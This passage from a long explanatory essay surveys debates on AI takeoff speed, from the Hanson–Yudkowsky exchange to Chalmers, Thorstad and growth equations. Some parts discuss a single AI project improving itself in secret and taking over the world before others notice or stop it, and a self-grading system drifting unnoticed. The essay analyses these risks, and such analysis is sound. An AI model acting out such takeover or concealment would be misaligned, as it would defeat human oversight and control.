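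Yudkowsky also argued from a comparison between humans and apes. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human. Natural selection produced the difference in about five million years of fairly steady pressure, without needing exponentially more time for each step. He concluded that returns on better mind design do not shrink sharply up to human level, and he saw no reason for them to start shrinking at that point.

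Hanson replied that he had "yet to comprehend this argument". Paul Christiano later answered more specifically that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill with technology, so it is no surprise that they are useless at it, and human ability could shoot up once selection began to favour it. AI companies, by contrast, have been trying to make useful systems all along, so they should already have found most of the easy gains. This considerably weakens the comparison between evolution and AI development, though a late discovery could still suddenly make many other abilities work.

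Yudkowsky expected the jump to stay inside one project because improvements would be hard to transfer between AI systems. In 2008, developers trained each new AI program from raw data instead of importing knowledge from other programs. Two systems with different designs would store what they learned in incompatible forms, so an improvement would mostly help the system that made it. This was a fair description of AI in 2008, but it fits current practice poorly because developers now routinely download and adapt a network that another company has trained, or train their own model on another model's outputs.

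His prediction about generality has held up better. He doubted that the world would fill with AIs that each had human-like ability in a single field, because a machine that could do biology research would need abilities that carry over to other jobs. Today the same model can write software, prove theorems and discuss a medical diagnosis.

### Hanson's case for spread-out growth

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep everything secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

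The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart was working with the most powerful invention of the century and understood it earlier than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought that even a look at modern software would hardly have helped him, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights that build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because better tools had not given the team better brains.

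Much of the argument was about what Hanson called architecture, the basic design of a mind, and content, the mass of knowledge and small skills it holds. If progress comes mainly from content, many firms will accumulate it together, and no single firm will get far ahead. A local jump from architecture would require many powerful insights in close succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times better, but Hanson considered that "nowhere near enough" to take over the world. In the AI research he had read, he saw mostly variations on a few old designs.

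Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, while Hanson put more weight on content, meaning accumulated knowledge. The AI systems of 2026 partly support both views. They owe much of their ability to enormous quantities of text, but they learn from it by a general method. Their developers do not enter facts one at a time, as the builders of Cyc, a project Hanson admired, tried to do.

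Hanson also argued from economic history. His forecast in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, was based on how much the growth rate had jumped when farming arrived and again when industry did. According to the passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, a third jump of similar size would speed growth up by 60 to 250 times. The world economy was then doubling about every 15 years, and he expected it to double "in somewhere from a week to a month" after the jump. (Dividing 15 years by his multipliers gives about three weeks to three months.) An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky was not about whether change could be extremely fast.

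Yudkowsky objected that the forecast ignored what caused the jump. He suggested that a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ might cut the doubling time to about seven years, while a self-improving AI might cut it to well under a month. Hanson replied that his estimate covered all the possible causes together, because nobody knew which would come first.

Near the end, Hanson estimated how fast an AI would have to improve in the scenario he was rejecting. To go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world within a week, its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, doubling roughly every two and a half hours. He noted that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the total usually grows only exponentially. A model that includes only two of these factors and ignores diminishing returns can easily reach infinity.

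Yudkowsky thought the figure of twenty orders of magnitude in a week was wrong, except perhaps for the very end of the process. He added that his argument would work just as well if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if outsiders noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that organisations have kept secrets for two years before. By this stage the debate had largely shifted from speed to whether a project could grow powerful without the rest of the world noticing, copying or stopping it.

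Yudkowsky listed some outcomes that would count against his view. In one, researchers with only a partial understanding of intelligence would bring a system up to average human ability fairly smoothly, with little self-improvement by the system. Progress over the past decade has mostly looked like this, although AI has now begun to speed up AI research measurably. Yudkowsky has since written that the neural networks of the 2010s became general faster and earlier than in the account he defended against Hanson. But he expected the real jump to come when AI does AI theory for itself, and no system has yet carried out that cycle of self-improvement without people.

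### Reinvested intelligence

In 2013, Yudkowsky tried to turn the debate into a question about returns on investment, asking how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. To explain why small differences might matter, he used the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The chain reaction in a reactor grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer than one.

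Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes, by which time it would have risen about 16,000-fold. Growth was this slow because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been just under 1. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The two cases have the same gain per round but different generation times, meaning the time needed to go once around the loop.

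An AI has a generation time too. If each round of improvement requires a new chip factory, the loop takes years. If the AI only has to rewrite its software or rent more computers, it may take days. Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Returns grow only with the logarithm of effort. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back 3 (using logarithms to base 10). If it reinvests those as well, it gets back 3.001, so the loop adds almost nothing.
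- **Combustion (k just above 1).** Growth stays roughly exponential, as in the world economy, and AI gradually shortens the doubling time. No single AI matters much beside billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with a short generation time).** One AI quickly improves its own software and hardware. By the time the easy gains run out, it is clever enough to design new physical technology.

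Yudkowsky presented the problem as open and did not claim to have measured k. He asked each side to write down the returns it assumed, so that others could check them against history.

Bostrom took up the same problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His classes of fast, moderate and slow takeoff go by length alone. To explain what decides the length, he proposed the relation

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

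Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a team supplies 100 units of effort a month and each point of intelligence takes 10 units, so the system gains 10 points a month. Then the system becomes able to work on itself and adds 900 units a month, for a total of 1,000. If a point still takes 10 units, the system now gains 100 points a month. If the easy improvements are gone and a point takes 50 units, it gains 20. If a point takes 100 units, it gains 10, the same as before it could work on itself.

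Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply once the system did most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance might be low at about that point, since a system that had just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries, and there might be plenty of spare hardware for it to use. He concluded that a takeoff would probably be explosive. The philosopher David Thorstad has attacked this argument. Bostrom's relation between effort, recalcitrance and the rate of improvement is close to a definition, because people can measure recalcitrance only by seeing how much effort an improvement took. The relation can therefore help locate a disagreement without settling it. In his review of the book, Hanson repeated his objection that a single project was unlikely to match the capacity of the whole world quickly.

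### Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) made the main modern case for a gradual takeoff. It argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first. That version would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and weapons almost as strong as the more powerful AI would. The more powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed, and its lead over its predecessor would be small.

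He also offered a test that does not require measuring intelligence. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. The four-year period must end before the one-year doubling begins, because otherwise almost any four years that included that doubling would pass. Suppose annual growth is 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent over four years, then 100 per cent in the fifth. Output rises by only 94 per cent in the first four years, so this takeoff narrowly counts as fast.

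A takeoff can meet this definition of "slow" and still be very fast. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year and doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, far above any rate the world economy has ever reached. Even hyperbolic growth that took output to infinity eight years after the four-year doubling began would count as slow, because output would double in four years when eight years were left and in one year only when two were left.

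*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Systems well beyond human ability would follow within another year. The piece compares this kind of takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still steep.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a long argument between the two, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

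The test has a weakness because it measures economic output rather than what AI can do. Suppose AI improved smoothly for ten years, but regulation and habit kept most firms from using it until the most advanced systems overcame these barriers. Output would show a fast takeoff even though the technology had improved gradually. The test is also more likely to indicate a fast takeoff if superintelligence arrives sooner, because the economy will have had less time to adopt weaker systems.

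### Jumps in past technologies

If big jumps were common in other technologies, Yudkowsky's scenario would depend less on treating AI as an exception. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it extended until 2020. Researchers collected suspected jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which they offered a bounty. They then chose a measure for each case and gathered historical data.

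The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the time that had passed, so 100 years of progress in five years counted as a jump of 95 years. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. They called a jump robust if, in their judgement, it clearly broke with the earlier trend and was not noise in poor data.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump of ten or more years' progress, and twelve contained at least one large, robust jump. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, a German long-range gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor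 that worked at unusually high temperatures.

Some of these jumps happened when steady progress made a new use possible. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so. The record speed then roughly quadrupled. AI could produce a similar effect if a system became useful only once it could finish a whole job without help. Nuclear weapons support Yudkowsky's view better, since they used a new physical principle and a chain reaction with a threshold. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

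How early the Great Eastern was depends heavily on the curve that a researcher chooses. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But those warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Growth did not continue along the hyperbola, and it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

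On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which for a typical trend would mean roughly a 1 per cent chance in any decade. This is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked where it expected jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimated that about 4 technologies in 50 had a large, robust jump, and suggested that even this was too many. Jumps were also much more common in single features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what people wanted from the technology. That supports Christiano a little, since AI companies compete directly on usefulness.

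AI Impacts included two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. One was the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the main contest by a wide margin, although there were only two earlier years of data for comparison. These results are weaker evidence about takeoff than they seem, because measuring jumps in years sets a very high bar in a fast-moving field. If a measure doubles every year, a ten-year jump is a thousandfold increase, and a hundred-year jump is an increase by a factor of 10^30. AI could therefore go from human level to superintelligence within a year or two without registering as a large discontinuity.

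Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had changed speed sharply at some point, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump is often the start of a faster trend, so it would be a mistake to wait for progress to return to its earlier rate.

### The positions of 2025 and 2026

MIRI still expects a short takeoff. Its *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025) argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Its main example is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professional to never losing to the strongest. The example shows that the range of human ability can be narrow, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. Chess has the same advantages,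 but chess programs took decades to go from amateur to champion level.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, also expects very rapid change but does not tie it to a single runaway system. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), also from Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive this progress, in which AI improves AI software, chip design or chip production. A loop through software alone needs no new factories, so it could run fastest, and it would probably stay inside one company or country. A loop that included chip production would start more slowly and spread across many countries and industries.

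This partly reconciles the two positions in the 2008 debate, since Yudkowsky was roughly describing the software loop and Hanson the wider one. Both could happen, and if software gains ran out early, the wider loop could continue without them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a takeoff altogether in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt the buildings and reorganised the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, because laboratory methods must first be turned into products, which firms, hospitals and courts adopt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They still think AI will be important, but they expect people to have time to adapt and to stay in control.

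Narayanan and Kapoor's case is persuasive for technology that the public must buy and trust. It is less persuasive for AI research, because a company that automates its own laboratory needs very few other people to change their habits. They can reply that whatever the laboratory produces won't have much effect until it spreads through the outside world, which happens slowly. Max More made almost the same point against Vinge in 1998.

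### Where the sides only seem to disagree

Estimates of takeoff speed depend on which milestones mark the start and end, even when the forecast of events is the same. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 25 per cent, counting from AI that could do 20 per cent of the cognitive work in the world economy to AI that could do all of it. Using the same forecast, he put the chance at about 10 per cent when he counted from the automation of 20 per cent of AI research to the automation of all of it.

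The choice of measure causes similar confusion. Somebody who expects AI to improve smoothly and become superintelligent within two years could be on the fast side by the measure in LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*, which is speed alone. The same person could be on the gradual side by AI Impacts' standard and on either side by Christiano's test.

Better definitions would not end the argument, though. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about the risk of human extinction, a wider subject than takeoff, differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Two guests, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, disagreed about how fast capability would arrive and whether people could recover from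 failures. Speakers also left about 40 per cent of their definitions unstated, so a listener could easily miss a difference in definitions.

Two disagreements about takeoff remain even when everyone uses the same definitions. One is whether improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The other is whether a project can turn a lead in AI into power without the cooperation of suppliers, customers and governments. Events could provide evidence on both. If AI came to do nearly all the research at the leading companies and they still stayed within a few months of one another, Hanson's view would become much more plausible. Yudkowsky's view would become much more plausible if one company's lead grew month after month while its rivals had similar computers and staff.

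## Philosophers on the argument for an intelligence explosion

The main question in the small philosophical literature on the singularity is also whether improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, thought academics had neglected the subject because it seemed so speculative. He spoke about it at the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009 and published his argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He reconstructed Good's reasoning as numbered premises so that sceptics would have to say which one they rejected.

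### From human-level AI to AI++

Chalmers uses three levels of ability. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
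3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Each line of the argument also assumes that no "defeater", such as a war or a ban, prevents the development it predicts. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The argument would therefore succeed if AI arrived in 2150, AI+ in 2180 and AI++ in 2220, with no sudden jump, so someone who expects a gradual takeoff can accept all of it. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

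The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. He complained in an article for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, that Chalmers refused to define any of the three levels. Chalmers does define them in the paper, but loosely, because the definitions rely partly on the difference in intelligence between a person and a mouse, which nobody has measured.

Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in the second argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on one of them, so our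 existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers later treated the evolutionary argument as secondary.

The second premise requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because parents who get better at it do not have cleverer children. Simulating a brain may not be either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. He expected machine learning to be extendible, and so far it has been.

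A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might see no advantage in creating its own replacement. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, when he discussed this with them, that the American government would probably not prevent such research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

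### The proportionality thesis

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that human designers score 100 and the best machine they can design scores 110. Because that machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, the thesis implies that it can design a machine at least 10 per cent better than their best, with a score of at least 121. The next machine scores at least 133, and at this rate the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the human designers. If each machine took a year to build, reaching that level would take about half a century of steady growth.

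The outcome depends heavily on the gain per generation. The table compares four assumptions about that gain, each starting from the same machine with a score of 110.

| Generation | Gains grow (10%, 20%, 30% …) | Gains stay at 10% | Gains shrink slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% …) | Gains halve (10%, 5%, 2.5% …) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 132 | 121 | 116 | 116 |
| 3 | 172 | 133 | 119 | 118 |
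| 10 | 6,704 | 259 | 133 | 121.3 |
| 20 | 73 million | 673 | 142 | 121.4 |
| Ceiling | none | none | none | 121.4 |

The last column uses Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. As with Good's argument, improvement can continue forever and still stay below a limit, and here no machine gets past 121.4. Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling, though. In the next-to-last column, the tenth gain is a tenth of the first and the hundredth is a hundredth of the first, and the total still grows without limit. But it takes about 620 generations to reach 200 and about 6 billion to reach 1,000, so the lack of a ceiling would not matter in practice.

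In one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that each machine might improve on its maker by less and less. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his proof rules this out by definition, because a machine counts as the next in the series only if it exceeds its maker's intelligence by at least a fixed amount. This keeps the proof valid, but McDermott could still ask why there should always be such a machine. Chalmers thought his argument might well depend entirely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

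The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last on one scale, the steps are equal on a logarithmic version of that scale, so each is a smaller percentage increase than the one before. Chalmers conceded this and asked only for a scale that fits ordinary judgements. He also gave a version of the argument that does not rely on intelligence. It needs one ability that machines can use to build successors with more of it, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which improves along with the first. Programming is easier to test than intelligence, but a machine could keep getting better at it without improving at other things, such as making peace.

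A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley parodied Good's argument with another of the same form. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher, and because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, superteachers would train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". The parody seems absurd because people doubt that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because human brains limit what any pupil can absorb. Chalmers thought AI design might differ on both counts, but showing that it does requires evidence about AI.

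He also had a reply that does not depend on the thesis. Even if machines could never use much better methods of thinking than people do, they could think faster and there could be more of them. He imagined a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Each genius would have to think roughly 160 million times faster than a human, but none would have to be cleverer.

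### The AAAI panel of 2009

Most AI researchers at the time did not take any of this seriously. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell. Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel's subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely.

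Horvitz and Selman gave no argument for this view in their interim report, but they noted that AI scientists found their field's progress somewhat disappointing, which probably had some influence. Some panelists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different forms of it, much as Chalmers began to do the next year. In slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?*, Selman said that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computers were starting to recognise what they saw. This advance was a reason to expect faster progress in AI, but it had little to do with whether machines could keep improving themselves.

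### Thorstad's five grounds

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) makes the fullest philosophical case for the sceptics. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He rejects the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond that of people. That claim is stronger than Chalmers's conclusion, which requires only a large total gain within decades.

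#### The strength of the claim

Thorstad first argues that proponents of an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof, because the growth they describe is so unusual. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it grows that much in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. In Thorstad's view, such a claim deserves little belief until there is strong evidence for it, and showing that it is physically possible is not enough.

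How unusual the predicted growth would be depends on the comparison. In the comments under *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, Riley Harris's digest of Thorstad's paper, one reader argued that growth had accelerated for most of human history, so further acceleration would not be unusual. Another replied that economies had moved through successively faster kinds of growth, each of them steady, which differs from continuous acceleration. Kremer's long population series gives the first reader some support, but Thorstad can point to von Foerster's curve, which fitted such data well and then failed. He is entitled to ask for evidence, but this objection adds little to his other four, because they are his reasons for thinking the claim unlikely.

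#### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and the rest live deeper and are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more people and money into it. A clever machine would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

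The best reply is that the number of fishermen can grow too, and Thorstad's chip figures illustrate it. If capacity doubled every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, and each needed only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. Now suppose that AI does the research and that each doubling of computing power also doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling then takes only 57 per cent as long as the last. Ideas get harder to find throughout, and progress still speeds up. (This leaves out the cost of factories and the trouble of coordinating more researchers, both of which would slow it down.)

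The calculation assumes that twice as many copies of an AI do twice as much research. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defend something close to this in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics. When they posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that copies of one AI are identical, while each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. One of them answered that the copies could retrain and work on different problems, and that a company that keeps hiring humans has to take less and less able people. The commenter accepted this for a couple of copies, but thought that a large company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would be a "groupthink factory". The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many copies of an excellent researcher a company could add before a new human recruit might be more useful.

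#### Bottlenecks

Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion, because a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. For example, if engineers speed up nine tenths of a computation without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster. He expects AI research to have many bottlenecks, including mines, chip factories and power stations.

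His own example supports a weaker conclusion, that the bottleneck limits the speed of research without stopping it. Research that ran ten times faster would get through a century's work in a decade. The bottleneck also has little effect at first. When the other nine tenths run twice as fast, research as a whole is already about 1.8 times as fast, and it approaches the tenfold limit only after much larger speedups. One reader of Harris's summary added that researchers can often work around a shortage, for example by designing methods that learn from less data.

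Checking improvements may be a harder bottleneck to get around. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that faster search for improvements becomes self-improvement only if something independent of the system tests whether each change helps. A computer can check a proof or time a program in seconds, but finding out whether a new training method has produced better scientific judgement may take months. A system that graded its own work could drift for many rounds without anyone noticing.

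#### Physical limits

Chips already have parts only about ten times as wide as an atom, and they overheat if engineers run too much power through them. Thorstad argues that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar limits.

Hardly anyone disputes this, but it matters a great deal where the limits are. Chalmers thought it very unlikely that evolution had stopped close to the highest intelligence that physics allows. Ord points out that growth may continue for many orders of magnitude before it levels off. If AI research became a million times more productive and then stopped improving, there would be no mathematical singularity, but people would still have to deal with the consequences. Physical limits are therefore a weak objection to superintelligence, though they are a strong one to infinite growth, which almost no one predicts.

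#### Slow returns to hardware

The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. If that holds generally, even exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

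Some of this comes from the choice of scale. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, but chess odds are unlikely to satisfy him, because better odds at chess need not mean better research.

A stronger reply is that more hardware also adds workers, since thirty-three million times the computing power can run thirty-three million times as many copies of the same program, even if no copy is any cleverer. Ord observes that many recent models of an intelligence explosion actually describe an explosion of labour. Extra copies would not support Thorstad's hypothesis, which is about intelligence, but they might speed up research a good deal.

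### The supporting arguments

Thorstad also examines the evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom offered. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis mainly with one example. He suggested that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that gains stay large over many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at design, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design computers.

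Both objections are good. Chalmers could reply that the thesis need not hold for ever, since he allowed a version limited to about a hundred rounds of improvement. But a single example from the 1930s or 1940s does not support even that version.

Thorstad finds several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance (the effort per unit of improvement) plausible, such as a system's ability to read whole libraries, but sees no reason why they should lead to superintelligence. He has been right about reading so far, since language models have read text on that scale and gained enormously from it without becoming superintelligent. Bostrom's other suggestions, such as that a single clever insight might set off the explosion, seem to Thorstad to restate the hypothesis.

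Thorstad is less convincing about Bostrom's use of history. Bostrom supposed that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as capacity rises. Thorstad answers that the effort put into chips rose eighteenfold, and concludes that recalcitrance was increasing. The effort needed for each doubling did increase, but in Bostrom's relation recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of capacity, and later doublings contain far more units. Over the 43 years in question, capacity grew about three-million-fold, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Bostrom was therefore roughly right about hardware. Thorstad's objection has to rest on his other point, that better hardware is not the same as greater intelligence.

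### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Three of Thorstad's grounds are mainly empirical: that ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks slow research, and that extra hardware brings slow returns. Physical limits certainly exist, but where they lie is also an empirical question. The burden of proof is a judgement about how surprising the claim is, and it changes as evidence on the other grounds comes in.

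The newest evidence is mostly about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad relied on drugs, crops and chips, but the fastest form of self-improvement would work through AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast that software has improved with how fast the human research effort behind it has grown, and finds that the software has probably improved faster. An explosion would need this, and it weakens Thorstad's case from other industries. But researchers also had more computers to experiment on every year. If the computers produced much of the progress, adding AI researchers without adding computers would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

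Direct evidence of machines improving machines is harder to interpret. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that every experiment designed to test Good's idea has produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, with people in control at every stage. If so, the results so far look like the last column of the table. But the systems tested were still much worse at research than people, so the results are weak evidence of what a system as good as its designers would do. AI is now measurably speeding up AI research, so the loop is no longer only theoretical.

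*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI that helps with research from a process in which each cycle's improvements make the next cycle more productive, with little human direction. No company has published evidence of such a self-sustaining process. To test the proportionality thesis, researchers would have to follow several generations of AI systems, hold staff and computing power fixed, and record how much each generation adds to the ability of the next.

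## When self-improvement would produce a mathematical singularity

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten objected to the word "singularity" in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, the university's technology policy centre. He wrote that a literal singularity would require the doubling time of machine intelligence to keep shrinking until it reached zero, and that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting this. Almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially, and even growth that is faster need not reach infinity.

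Paul Christiano answered in the comments that almost every measure of human output has grown super-exponentially over the long run. Population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. He did not expect growth rates to rise for ever, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if the rates rose much further. He suggested asking about growth of 10 and 100 per cent a year.

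Kremer's and Solomonoff's equations both reach infinity on a definite date, so Felten was wrong that there was no theory. He was right, though, that growth can outpace every exponential and still stay finite. Economists who model AI research have mostly used an equation that doesn't allow this kind of finite growth.

### The power law

The equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of AI capability, k is a constant and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 2, an AI that is twice as capable improves four times as fast. In the table, A always starts at 1 and k is 1, so every row begins by gaining one unit a year.

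| r | Kind of growth | A after ten years | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than a straight line | 4.6 | Never |
| 0 | Straight line | 11 | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 36 | Never |
| 0.9 | Tenth power of time | 1,024 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 22,026 | Never |
| 1.05 | Hyperbolic | 1,048,576 | Year 20 |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | Infinite | Year 10 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Infinite | Year 1 |

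Growth reaches a singularity for any r above 1, after 1/(r − 1) years with these numbers, but eventually falls behind every exponential for any r below 1. After the first year, though, the values for r = 0.9 and r = 1.05 are 2.59 and 2.79, less than 8 per cent apart.

### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published the usual starting point in 1995. His version of growth theory, called semi-endogenous, treats technology as the product of research but assumes that new ideas get harder to find. Its central equation is

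dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is.
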